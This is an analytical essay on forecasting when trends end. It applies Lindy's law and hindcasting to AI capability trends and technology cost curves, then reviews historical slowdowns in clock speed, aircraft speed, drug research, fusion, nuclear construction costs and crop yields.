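If curve fitting cannot show where a trend will end, the best alternative is to understand what drives it. Alexander recommends this first, but for people who think they know nothing about the causes, he offers Lindy's law as a fallback, which is to expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a visitor who knows nothing about a geyser except what a sign says about its last eruption. The visitor should expect another eruption fairly soon if the sign says 10 minutes ago, but not if it says 100,000 years ago.

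The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted a years so far and will last T years in total. Then a/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend continues for at least s more years if T is at least a + s, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + s). So

chance of lasting s more years = a/(a + s)

Alexander dates the trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026. The formula gives it a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years, and so a 22% chance of ending sooner. It has a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 10% chance of lasting at least 63 more.

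One problem is that Alexander describes the rule in terms of both the average and the median. The formula above has a median of seven more years, but its average is infinite, because it leaves a large enough chance of extremely long trends. A formula from the same family (statisticians call them Pareto distributions) with an average of seven more years is

chance of lasting s more years = (a/(a + s))²

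This gives a 40% chance of an end within two years, instead of 22%, and a median of only 2.9 more years. Alexander admits not knowing what it means to assume a Pareto distribution for AI.

The choice of trend and start date matters even more:

| Trend | Approximate age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress since GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
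| AI progress since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons since 2024 | 2 years | 50% |
| Faster growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1 year | 67% |

Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary choice. The essay's rule is to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which gives a later date. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, so the current trend was only about two years old when Alexander applied the rule as if it were seven. Anyone extending tenfold yearly growth should therefore use 50%, though 22% works for the weaker claim that AI will keep improving at some rapid rate.

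Neither figure is the chance of a plateau, because a trend can end without progress stopping. The older trend ended in 2024 because progress sped up. A trend can also end by slowing to half its rate, as Moore's yearly doubling of chip density did in 1975, and density still grew about 32-fold over the next decade.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People start plotting and debating a trend when it has become impressive or seems to be under strain, and either could make the present an unusual point in the trend. Most forecasters also know something about the trend's causes. For example, someone who expects yearly quadrupling of training compute to become unaffordable has a specific reason to doubt that the compute trend will last another seven years.

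Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level must either provide a model of AI progress or explain why Lindy's law doesn't apply. That seems fair, but people who predict that AI will reach it by a certain date have to justify their forecasts too. Going from a 12-hour horizon to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, or about 1.4 years at 131 days each. Lindy's law gives an 84% chance that the trend continues that long if it began in 2019, and 59% if it began in 2024.

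## Testing forecasts on the past and setting error bars

Lindy's law uses only a trend's age. A forecaster who has the data behind the trend can also test how well the same forecasting method would have worked at earlier dates. Statisticians call this hindcasting, and it provides a fair way to compare formulas and a basis for error bars.

### How a hindcast works

The forecaster picks a past date as the cutoff, hides all later data, fits a formula to the rest and extends it. Comparing the forecasts with what happened gives one error for each later date. The forecaster moves the cutoff forward, refits and repeats until the data run out. This produces many errors, which can be sorted by horizon, the time between the cutoff and the date being forecast.

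The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 for its capabilities index are enough for a small example. At each cut below, the method is to draw a straight line through the last five models to have set a record, then forecast the score of a record-setting model released about a year later:

| Data up to | Slope of the line | Model to forecast | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | 2.3 points a year | o3-pro (June 2025) | 130.9 | 147.5 |
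| 1 January 2025 | 22.7 points a year | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 164.8 | 155.1 |
| 1 July 2025 | 14.4 points a year | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.6 | 162.5 |

The first forecast missed the jump that came with reasoning models in September 2024. The second extrapolated that jump as a steady rate and overshot. The third was almost perfect, so testing only that date would have made the method look far better than it is. A proper hindcast therefore uses every possible cut. It should also use the figures available at the time. This example doesn't, because Epoch AI set the scale of its index with GPT-5, which came out after all three cuts.

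Choosing the formula with the smallest errors over the whole record would be easier, but it favours formulas with more adjustable constants. A quadratic becomes a straight line when its extra constant is zero, so its best fit is never worse than the line's. A curve with as many constants as data points can usually pass through every point. The straight line misses the five records used at the third cut by about a point. A polynomial with five constants passes through them exactly, but its forecast for June 2026 is about −4,500.

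Holding back data at random does not test extrapolation in a time series. Nguyen and Fithian used five-fold cross-validation to check estimates of how success depends on task length, dividing the data into five parts and predicting each from the other four. This method suits those estimates because they don't depend on release dates. Shuffling a series of yearly costs in the same way could let the fit use 2026 to predict 2025, which is interpolation.

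### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind. They wanted to know which of six published formulas best predicts a technology's cost:

| Law | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production |
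| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

For each of the 62 technologies and each possible cutoff date, they fitted every formula to all the data before the cutoff and recorded the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs after it. They dropped the Nordhaus formula because its forecasts were erratic, and the other five performed similarly. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons, and the formula from Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse at long ones, probably because its extra constant let it fit noise. Moore's law did slightly worse than Wright's at long horizons, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas, so the choice of formula matters much less than how erratic the technology is.

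The square root of the logarithmic error rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.025 for each extra year of horizon, so the logarithmic error itself grew at an increasing rate. Their forecast for home solar electricity, made with data up to 2009, was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five. These ranges reflect the typical error, so the true cost could easily fall outside them.

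Part of the error was there from the start, because Nagy and colleagues began their forecast on the fitted line instead of at the latest cost. Solar prices had recently risen above their long-term trend, so the forecast dropped sharply in its first year. Starting from the line makes sense if prices soon return to the trend, but not if a price rise is as likely as not to last.

### Deriving a prediction interval

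Farmer and Lafond instead start their forecast from the latest cost. They model the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift, where μ is the average yearly change in y. If the yearly shocks are independent with standard deviation K, the prediction interval follows in a few steps.

The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes. All the costs in between cancel out, so the estimate depends only on the first and last:

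estimated μ = (latest y − y from m years earlier) / m

The shocks in those m years make the estimate wrong by a random amount with variance K²/m. Projecting τ years ahead multiplies that error by τ and its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. The τ shocks still to come have a combined variance of K²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

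Suppose K = 0.1 and a forecaster uses ten yearly changes to forecast ten years ahead. The variance is 0.01 × (10 + 10) = 0.2, and the standard deviation is 0.45. Since y is a logarithm, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.45, or 1.56, either way. The actual cost has about a two-thirds chance of falling within that range. A 95% interval extends a factor of 2.4 either way, or about 2.75 after allowing for K being estimated from only ten changes.

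A K of 0.1 is typical of a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a technology improving at a rate of 0.5 a year, K would be about 0.4, and the factor of 1.56 would become 6. Forecasts for the fastest-improving technologies therefore need the widest error bars, though the expected gains are also much larger.

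The forecast is for the median cost. The average is higher because a cost twice the forecast adds more dollars than a cost half the forecast removes. With a variance of 0.2, the average is e^0.1 times the median, or about 10% more. Alberth (2007), in *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, found this effect in an earlier test of experience curves. The forecasts had little bias on a logarithmic scale but overestimated the savings in money. Anyone budgeting for a subsidy programme needs the average, because the median would underestimate the programme's cost.

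Alberth also warns that small errors in an experience curve's slope can greatly change the forecast of when a new technology will become competitive. If its cost has to fall tenfold, total production must double 10.3 times at a 20% saving per doubling, 9.3 times at 22%, and 11.6 times at 18%. The total production needed at 18% is five times that needed at 22%. Giving recent data more weight usually reduced the bias of Alberth's forecasts, which suggests that the slopes had changed over time.

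### Allowing for correlated shocks

To test their formula, Farmer and Lafond used only five yearly changes for each fit. This is far fewer than a forecaster would normally want, but it let them make 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. They divided each error by the technology's estimated K so that they could pool errors from steady and volatile technologies.

The errors grew with the horizon much as τ + τ²/m says they should, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to shocks that carry over from one year to the next. They replaced the single shock with

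yearly change in y = μ + v(this year) + θ·v(last year)

where v is a fresh random shock each year. If θ is 0.63, a shock that raises the logarithm of the cost by 0.10 this year raises it by another 0.063 next year. Some of this comes from how people record prices. A price that jumps in July raises this year's average by half the jump and next year's by the other half.

Each shock eventually moves the cost by 1 + θ times its original size. For long records and horizons, the correction multiplies the variance of the forecast error by approximately

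(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

which is 1.9 for θ = 0.63. With K = 0.1 and m = 10, the full formula gives these factors for one standard deviation either way:

| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.81 |
| 20 | 2.17 | 2.82 |

Farmer and Lafond set θ to 0.63 because that value made the predicted errors match the observed ones. It was difficult to judge whether the match was better than chance, because forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data. They therefore simulated many artificial collections of technologies with the same record lengths as the real ones, ran the same hindcast on each, and looked at how much the results varied. The real errors were compatible with a θ of 0.63 but not with a θ of zero.

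However, when they measured θ directly from each technology's record and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, which failed one of the main tests. The records are too short to measure θ well, but the difference suggests that 0.63 also compensates for other faults in the model, such as trends that changed. In later work, Lafond and colleagues used 0.23 for the same model. The more cautious value of 0.63 makes the interval only about 15% wider on a logarithmic scale.

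Two other results bear on whether trends last. Forecasts improved as m rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as expected if the underlying trends were constant. At long horizons, though, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and there were far fewer forecasts beyond that.

The pooled total also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The number of possible forecasts grows with roughly the square of a record's length, so long records supply a disproportionate share. The record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list imply that one series, US milk, supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts. Only nine technologies have records long enough for a 20-year forecast, and milk accounts for nearly half of those forecasts. Weighting every technology equally did not change the overall results, but the error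 bars at 20 years are still based on very few technologies.

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, using 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10, K = 0.15 and θ = 0.63. Their median forecast for 2030 was about 15 cents a watt in 2013 dollars, down from 82 cents in 2013, with a 95% interval from 2 cents to $1.13. They put the chance that the price would not fall by 2030 at about 5%. The interval is wide, but it comes from a method with a known track record. For comparison, they cite US forecasts of nuclear costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

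### Wright's law against Moore's law

Lafond and colleagues repeated the test for experience curves with 51 of the same technologies. They left out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. They also gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly more accurate than those from Moore's law, and mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. When one law gave a forecast that was much too high, the other usually did too.

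Sahal's argument explains most of this, since steady exponential growth in production makes the two laws equivalent. Lafond and colleagues also explain why uneven production doesn't separate them more. Forecasters estimate the experience exponent by comparing changes in cost with changes in cumulative production, and the estimate is precise only if cumulative production grows unevenly. But cumulative production smooths out good and bad years. If annual production grows by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production has a standard deviation of only about 2 points.

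For solar modules, the two laws give yearly declines of 0.1209 and 0.1213 in the logarithm of the price, with nearly identical intervals. According to Lafond and colleagues, the version of Alberth's study published in 2008 found experience curves vastly better than time trends. That study used different data and a different method from theirs. Two later tests on larger samples found that the two laws perform similarly.

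The laws give different error bars when production is about to change. Under Wright's law, the part of the variance that comes from estimating the slope grows with the square of future production growth. If a government programme doubles the growth rate of cumulative production, that part quadruples. With K = 0.1 and ten years of data, the ten-year variance rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the error factor from 1.56 to 2.03. The programme should make the technology cheaper if production drives costs, but it also takes the forecast further outside the range of past experience.

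### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI used hindcasting to test whether AI progress had sped up. It examined four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. On these scales, a straight line means steady progress.

Epoch AI compared eight curves, from the slowest, a single straight line, to the fastest, a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The rest, in between, were a line with one possible bend, several smoothly accelerating curves, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all others. Epoch AI fitted each curve to at least the first four or five models, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It chose the average error over the next six months as its main score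 before comparing the curves, so it could not pick the horizon that gave the most striking result.

The pair of lines did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't settle how fast progress is now. Epoch AI checked how secure each result was by removing single observations, or short blocks of them, and seeing whether another curve then did better. It also tried different ways of choosing the data, such as counting only numbered releases from three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions.

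The single straight line performed best on WeirdML V2. One possible reason is that the benchmark's limits on attempts and tools hold reasoning models back. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before those models, so the test could have missed a change in slope.

The winning formula was also chosen with hindsight. Epoch AI's first cutoff for its own index was June 2024, three months before OpenAI released a reasoning model, when a forecaster would have had no reason to fit separate lines for reasoning and other models. Hiding the later data keeps it from affecting the fitted numbers, but not the choice of formula. The date of the break is also uncertain, since an earlier Epoch AI analysis put it in April 2024, before any reasoning model was available. The hindcast is good evidence that a single straight line no longer describes these three measures, but much weaker evidence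 that anyone could have forecast the change.

In its September update, Epoch AI estimated the two rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models, based on 13 record-setting models, and 6 points a year for the rest, based on 10. It also published a 90% prediction interval for the next record. To calculate the interval, it refitted the line to each of 500 resampled versions of the index, assumed that a new model would scatter around each line as the earlier ones had, and pooled the results. For 1 January 2027, the trend gives 170 points, with an interval from 166 to 176.

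That interval assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of earlier models' distances. In a random walk, a model that scored two points above the line would raise the expected scores of its successors by two points as well, and the uncertainty would grow faster. Epoch AI's interval widens only from 8 points in June 2026 to 10 in January 2027. Such slow widening is reasonable for a few months ahead, but the interval would probably be too narrow for several years. The line also doesn't account for periods without a new record, because it is fitted only to record scores. When Epoch AI collected the data on 1 September, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 for twelve weeks, while the trend line had risen by more than three points. In the April test, Epoch AI checked for this by also using the best score available on each day.

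### Missing failures and short records

A hindcast measures how well a method did on the technologies someone kept records of. Alberth concedes that all the technologies he studied had achieved some success, and Lafond and colleagues say that their sample probably has a strong bias because it comes from experience curves that other researchers had published. Farmer and Lafond add to the problem by requiring a significant improvement over the whole record, since a forecaster at an earlier date would not have had the later data.

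If a technology's cost fell by about 10% a year for ten years and then rose at the same rate for ten, its average change would be zero, so Farmer and Lafond would have removed it. Yet a ten-year forecast made at the turning point would have been too low by a factor of more than seven. Even a few such cases would noticeably increase the pooled errors at long horizons.

The sample is also narrow. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of their 53 technologies as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. Many of these records come from a single 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so they stop just before the 1973 oil shock raised the cost of making many of these products. Error bars from this sample may not apply unchanged to AI.

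AI forecasters cannot yet build an equivalent collection of their own. The time between the first data cutoffs in Epoch AI's test and its publication covers only two to four separate six-month periods, depending on the measure. The many forecasts within those periods overlap, and none provides much evidence of how well a curve predicts five years ahead.

If shocks accumulate as in a random walk, the estimated slope depends on the first and last values, so its accuracy depends on how many years the record covers and hardly at all on how many models were released in between. The forecast variance is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years forecast and m is the number of years observed. When a two-year trend is extended by four years, this sum is 4 + 8, and the second term, which comes from uncertainty about the slope, makes up two thirds of the variance.

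METR's series covers more time but has few points. Ge and colleagues had only 15 when they disputed its exponential trend. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so it may never be possible to test forecasts made from it over a long period on the same scale.

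## Cases in which measured progress slowed

Most hindcasts leave out failures, so six well-known disappointments are a useful supplement. Their causes were quite different, and only some were visible in the performance curve before progress slowed.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs through per second. Clock speed rose about 200-fold from Intel's 386, released in 1985, to the Pentium 4, according to *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. Clock speeds have stagnated since the early 2000s.

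The increase relied on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. A transistor's power use is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose a new generation of chips makes every dimension 0.7 times as large. Capacitance falls to 0.7, and engineers can lower the voltage to 0.7 and raise the clock speed by 1/0.7, or 43%. Each transistor then uses

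0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = 0.49

times as much power. It also takes up 0.49 times the area, so the chip gets faster without producing more heat per square millimetre.

*Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) found that Intel's clock speeds had doubled with each generation. Horowitz (2014) reports that voltage in the 1990s fell roughly with the square root of the size of a chip's features, to about 0.84 of its previous value each generation instead of 0.7. At those rates, each transistor would use about 0.99 times as much power (0.7 × 0.84² × 2) on half the area, so heat per square millimetre would roughly double every generation. By similar arithmetic, Danowitz and colleagues calculate that it should have risen 200-fold between the 386 and the Pentium 4. Better circuit design kept the actual rise to about 32-fold.

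Lowering the voltage faster would have caused another problem, because a transistor that switches on at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off. Borkar assumed this leakage would grow fivefold per generation.

Forecasts from just before the break were far too high. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, written when the Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 GHz, passes on Intel's claim that its processors would run at 10 GHz on less than one volt by 2005. The industry also published a joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The trade site Design & Reuse gives figures from the 1999 edition, Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, gives those from 2001, and ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) has the later, lower ones. All are in GHz:

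| Forecast | For 2005 | For 2010 | For 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 roadmap | 4.2 | | |
| Intel, around 2000 | 10 | | |
| 2001 roadmap | 5.2 | 11.5 | 28.8 |
| 2007 roadmap | | 5.9 | 9.2 |

The 2001 edition of the roadmap raised the clock speed forecast for 2005 only three years before the trend ended. In May 2004, Intel acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004). That October, Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) covered reports that Intel, whose fastest chip ran at 3.6 GHz, had dropped its planned 4 GHz Pentium. Even the 2007 roadmap, which cut expected annual growth to about 8%, was too optimistic. In 2015 and 2016, readers returning to the AnandTech article could cite only AMD and IBM chips running at 5 to 5.5 GHz.

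The roadmap was partly a set of targets for suppliers, and Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in writing it. Other people treated its numbers as facts. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* charts clock speeds through 2016. According to the chart's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, all the figures from 2001 on came from the roadmap, so the last years of the exponential were a forecast.

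Engineers could see years ahead why clock speeds would stop rising so quickly. In 1999 Borkar extended the trends in clock speed, voltage and chip size, and found that a chip's power use would rise from 100 watts to about 2,000 by 2010. Kahng's slides describe another limit. Each doubling in clock speed combined a 1.4-fold gain from faster transistors with another 1.4-fold gain from doing less work per cycle, and designers were running out of work to remove. Kahng concluded that speeds could not keep doubling every generation. These limits did not show up in the clock-speed data because designers kept meeting their speed targets until the heat became unmanageable.

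Chipmakers then put two or more slower processor cores on each chip. Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, 16 cores finish it 6.4 times as fast as one, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Still, computer performance slowed less than clock speeds did. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results on a standard processor test from 2017 to 2024, and the scores kept rising although clock speeds had stopped increasing.

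### Aircraft speed

The official air speed record doubled about every 12 years between 1939 and 1965, rising from 755 km/h with a propeller to 3,331 km/h with jet engines. Extending that trend from 1965 would have put aeroplanes at orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, in 2002. The only noticeable increase since 1965 came in 1976, when the US Air Force's SR-71 set the current record of 3,530 km/h.

Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as a series of three or four engine types, each of which improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it. Propellers lose efficiency as the tips of their blades approach the speed of sound. Heat limits jets, because air that a fast aircraft brings to a stop warms up in proportion to the square of the aircraft's speed. The air warms by about 480°C at the SR-71's record speed and by four times as much at twice that speed, heat that few materials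 survive for long.

Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, a rocket-powered research plane, reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967. But rockets have to carry their own oxygen, and few customers would pay for faster aircraft. Astral Codex Ten attributes the standstill to a lack of "economic/regulatory will". The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned too much fuel per seat to compete with ordinary jets. Airlines chose the jets that were cheaper to run, which still cruise at roughly the speed they did in the 1960s.

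According to Astral Codex Ten, a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engine type, and a smart economist could have predicted that nobody would fund its successor. That seems right, but a forecaster would have needed both predictions. An engineer in 1935 who knew the limits of propellers but did not foresee jets would have predicted a ceiling several times too low.

### New drugs per research dollar

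Drug research productivity fell for 60 years. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues divided the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, they found that this ratio had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called the trend Eroom's law, which is "Moore's law" with "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell put the total fall by 2010 at roughly a hundredfold.

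At the observed rate of decline in research productivity, spending on drug development has to grow by 8% a year just to keep the number of new drugs constant. Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* puts the average cost of a new drug at $2.17 billion by 2010, including failures. The essay also extends the trend to 2329, when one drug would cost more than the world's economic output, and calls this extrapolation ludicrous.

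The decline is odd because research tools were getting much better. Scannell points out that the efficiency of some research inputs rose as fast as that of computer chips, and that DNA sequencing improved even faster. A forecaster who used the cost of sequencing as the performance measure would have expected a large increase in new medicines.

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. A new drug has to beat every existing one, including old drugs that are now cheap and good, so each success makes the next one harder. Regulators tighten their rules after each safety scandal and rarely loosen them again. Companies responded to competition by adding staff and money. They also relied too heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target, which turned out to be a poor guide to what works in patients. The first two causes are requirements that rise over time, and they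 would make each approval more expensive even if the science stayed equally productive. Their effects are hard to separate from those of the other two, because all four would produce the same decline.

The number of new drugs approved per dollar of research spending stopped falling around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel, Jack Scannell and colleagues, reported that it had since risen somewhat, and attributed much of the rise to better information, such as human genetics, which helps companies drop weak candidates sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 59 in 2018. Many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, for which companies can often run smaller trials.

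Part of any such recovery can come from slower growth in spending, because the ratio compares this year's approvals with this year's spending, although most of the money behind a drug was spent long before. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop and research productivity stays constant. If spending grows by 8% a year, today's spending is 2.16 times the spending that produced today's drugs. If growth slows to 3%, that factor gradually falls to 1.34, and the ratio improves by about 60% over the decade before levelling off, without any improvement in research.

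### Fusion

A fusion reactor has to keep its fuel hot and dense for long enough. Researchers track progress with the triple product, which multiplies the density of the fuel, its temperature, and the time for which it holds its heat. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, collected the published results, and Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, updated them. For a recent small machine, ST40, the calculation is

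5.5 × 10^19 particles per m³ × 9.6 keV × 0.012 s = 6.3 × 10^18

where keV is a unit of temperature. A tokamak, the doughnut-shaped magnetic device on which most of the field has concentrated, needs about 10^21 to produce as much fusion power as it takes in for heating, so ST40 is short by a factor of about 160.

Fusion researchers often say that the record triple product doubled every 1.8 years from around 1970, faster than Moore's law. By the mid-1990s the best tokamaks were within about a factor of ten of what a power plant needs, and at that rate they would have reached it in six years. But the tokamak record set by the American machine TFTR in 1996 still stood in 2025, by which time the old trend would have raised the triple product another 70,000-fold. The record for gain, the ratio of fusion power to heating power, also still stood in 2025, having been set by the European machine JET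 in 1997.

Wurzel and Hsu explain that JET's later campaigns, which ran until 2023, aimed for long pulses and for practice with methods for ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction in France. Their low gains therefore do not necessarily mean that tokamak physics had reached its limit. Two shots, from 2021 and 2023, had gains of only 0.33 and 0.37 but released record amounts of energy, 59 and 69 megajoules.

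The lack of a larger machine better explains the pause in tokamak progress. A bigger plasma holds its heat for longer, so tokamak builders had relied on size for much of their progress, and no tokamak larger than JET came into operation for the next quarter of a century. Plotted against machine size, the record ends without flattening, and it will continue only when ITER or a smaller machine with stronger magnets, such as SPARC in Massachusetts, produces results. Physics still matters because it determines how much larger, and so how much more expensive, the next machine has to be. In the 1990s, governments could have predicted the pause from the construction schedule alone.

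Meanwhile, a different approach has advanced at the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses small fuel capsules with lasers. In December 2022 it got 1.5 times as much energy out of the fuel as the lasers delivered, and in April 2025 it got 4.13 times as much. These figures exclude the far larger amount of electricity needed to run the lasers. The triple product does not reflect this progress. Once the fuel burns well, it blows itself apart sooner and holds its heat for a shorter time, so the best shots have lower triple products than weaker ones. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop plotting the facility's triple product after a shot in August 2021 and switch to gain, the ratio of energy released to laser energy delivered.

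### Nuclear construction costs

Nuclear reactors in the United States became much more expensive as the country built more of them, although an experience curve predicts that they get cheaper. Costs were already rising for reactors begun in the late 1960s, and rose further after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when regulators demanded changes to half-built plants.

Arnulf Grubler calculated in 2010 that construction costs per unit of capacity had more than tripled between France's first nuclear reactors and its last, even though building a standardised fleet under one state-owned utility should have made learning easier. He called this "negative learning by doing". French state auditors published figures in 2012 that showed a much smaller rise. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared several countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*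 (2016) and found steep cost increases in the United States, milder ones in France, and falling costs in South Korea.

The dispute is partly about which costs to count. Lovering and colleagues used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if the builder finished it in one night and paid no interest. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler objected that this measure leaves out the cost of delay, and they also questioned the Korean figures. If a builder spends evenly over the construction period and borrows at 8%, interest adds about 23% to the cost of a plant that takes five years and 68% to one that takes twelve. If the two plants have the same overnight cost, the owner of the slower one pays over a third more.

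Both sides agree that the cost of building American nuclear plants rose steeply. The likely causes include stricter safety rules, designs that kept changing and became more complex, and slower work on site. Each new rule may well have been worth the money, but a cost curve doesn't measure the added safety. Utilities also largely stopped ordering plants in the 1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed, so builders had fewer chances to repeat a design.

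A simple extrapolation of US reactor costs would have been more accurate than the experts' forecasts. The forecasts that Farmer and Lafond cited stayed far too low for decades, although actual costs were trending upwards throughout. Forecasters preferred engineering estimates of what the next reactor ought to cost.

### Crop yields

Farm statistics allow a more careful test than any of these, because many countries have grown the same crops for decades. In *Distinguishing between yield advances and yield plateaus in historical crop production trends*, Grassini, Eskridge and Cassman (2013) fitted six shapes to each of 36 records of rice, wheat and maize yields from 1965 to about 2010. The shapes included a straight line, an exponential, a line that changes slope once, a line that stops at a plateau, and a curve that levels off gradually. To choose among them, they required statistically significant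 parameters, small errors, and no pattern in the errors over time.

Straight lines, with or without a break, described every yield record adequately. A steady yearly gain is a shrinking percentage of a rising yield. Indian rice, for example, gained 45 kg per hectare every year, which was about 3% of the yield in 1970 and 1.3% in 2010. In 14 of the 36 cases the line ended in a plateau, and in two more it bent sharply downwards. The plateaus covered a third of the world's rice and 27% of its wheat.

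Many official forecasts of crop yields assumed steady percentage growth. One projected that Californian rice yields would grow by 1.4% a year from 2010 to 2050, although they had not risen since 1990. A widely publicised goal for US maize, 20 tonnes per hectare by 2030, required yearly gains of 506 kg per hectare, more than four times the historical rate of 114 kg.

To see how soon anyone could have recognised a plateau, Grassini and colleagues removed the flat years and added them back one at a time until the break became statistically significant. This took between 4 and 18 years, depending on how much yields varied with the weather, and typically about eight in favourable climates. Wheat yields in northwest Europe had been rising by 120 kg a year, so after eight flat years they were nearly a tonne below their old trend, a gap of about 13% of the yield.

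Newer data have confirmed some of these plateaus and cast doubt on others. *Agronomic management drives the wheat yield plateau in high-yielding environments* finds that wheat yields in northwest Europe have stayed at about 7.4 tonnes per hectare since the mid-1990s. The evidence for a plateau in French maize is weaker. The original study had only seven years of data after the supposed break, the fewest for any of its plateaus, and *Yield trends, variability and stagnation analysis of major crops in France*, with data up to 2016, lists maize among the crops that did not stagnate. Results for German wheat have changed as more data became available. In *Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops*, a plateau starting in 1999 fitted farm yields significantly better than a straight line, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers added the 2013 and 2014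 harvests. With still more years of data, the northwest Europe study again finds German yields flat. These cases suggest some caution about plateaus inferred from fewer than ten flat years and about claims that two good harvests have ended one.

Grassini and colleagues think the main cause is a biological ceiling set by each region's sunlight, temperature and water. Average yields level off somewhat below it, because the last improvements require fine adjustments that cost farmers more than they bring in. Earlier growth also came from steps farmers could take only once, such as switching to short-stemmed varieties and starting to use fertiliser. A lack of research money is a less likely cause, at least in China, where spending on agricultural research tripled between 1981 and 2000 while gains in rice yields became negligible. But the northwest European study attributes the plateau to how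 farmers manage their fields, which would mean that it is partly a choice and could end if prices or rules changed.

### Which causes showed in the curve

Most of these cases have more than one cause, but one usually dominates:

| Case | Main cause | Warning in the curve itself | Warning elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Physical limit | None | Heat per square millimetre |
| Crop yields | Physical limit | Falling percentage growth | Estimates of the biological ceiling |
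| Fusion (tokamaks) | Inputs stopped growing | None | No larger machine due for decades |
| Aircraft speed | Demand moved elsewhere | None | Fuel costs, noise rules |
| Drug research | Rising requirements | Steady decline from 1950 | Tighter rules, better old drugs |
| US nuclear power | Rising requirements | Costs rising from the late 1960s | New safety rules |

Rising requirements were the easiest to see, because they kept raising the cost of new drugs and reactors for many years. Forecasters who missed them had either ignored the record or watched another measure, such as the price of DNA sequencing.

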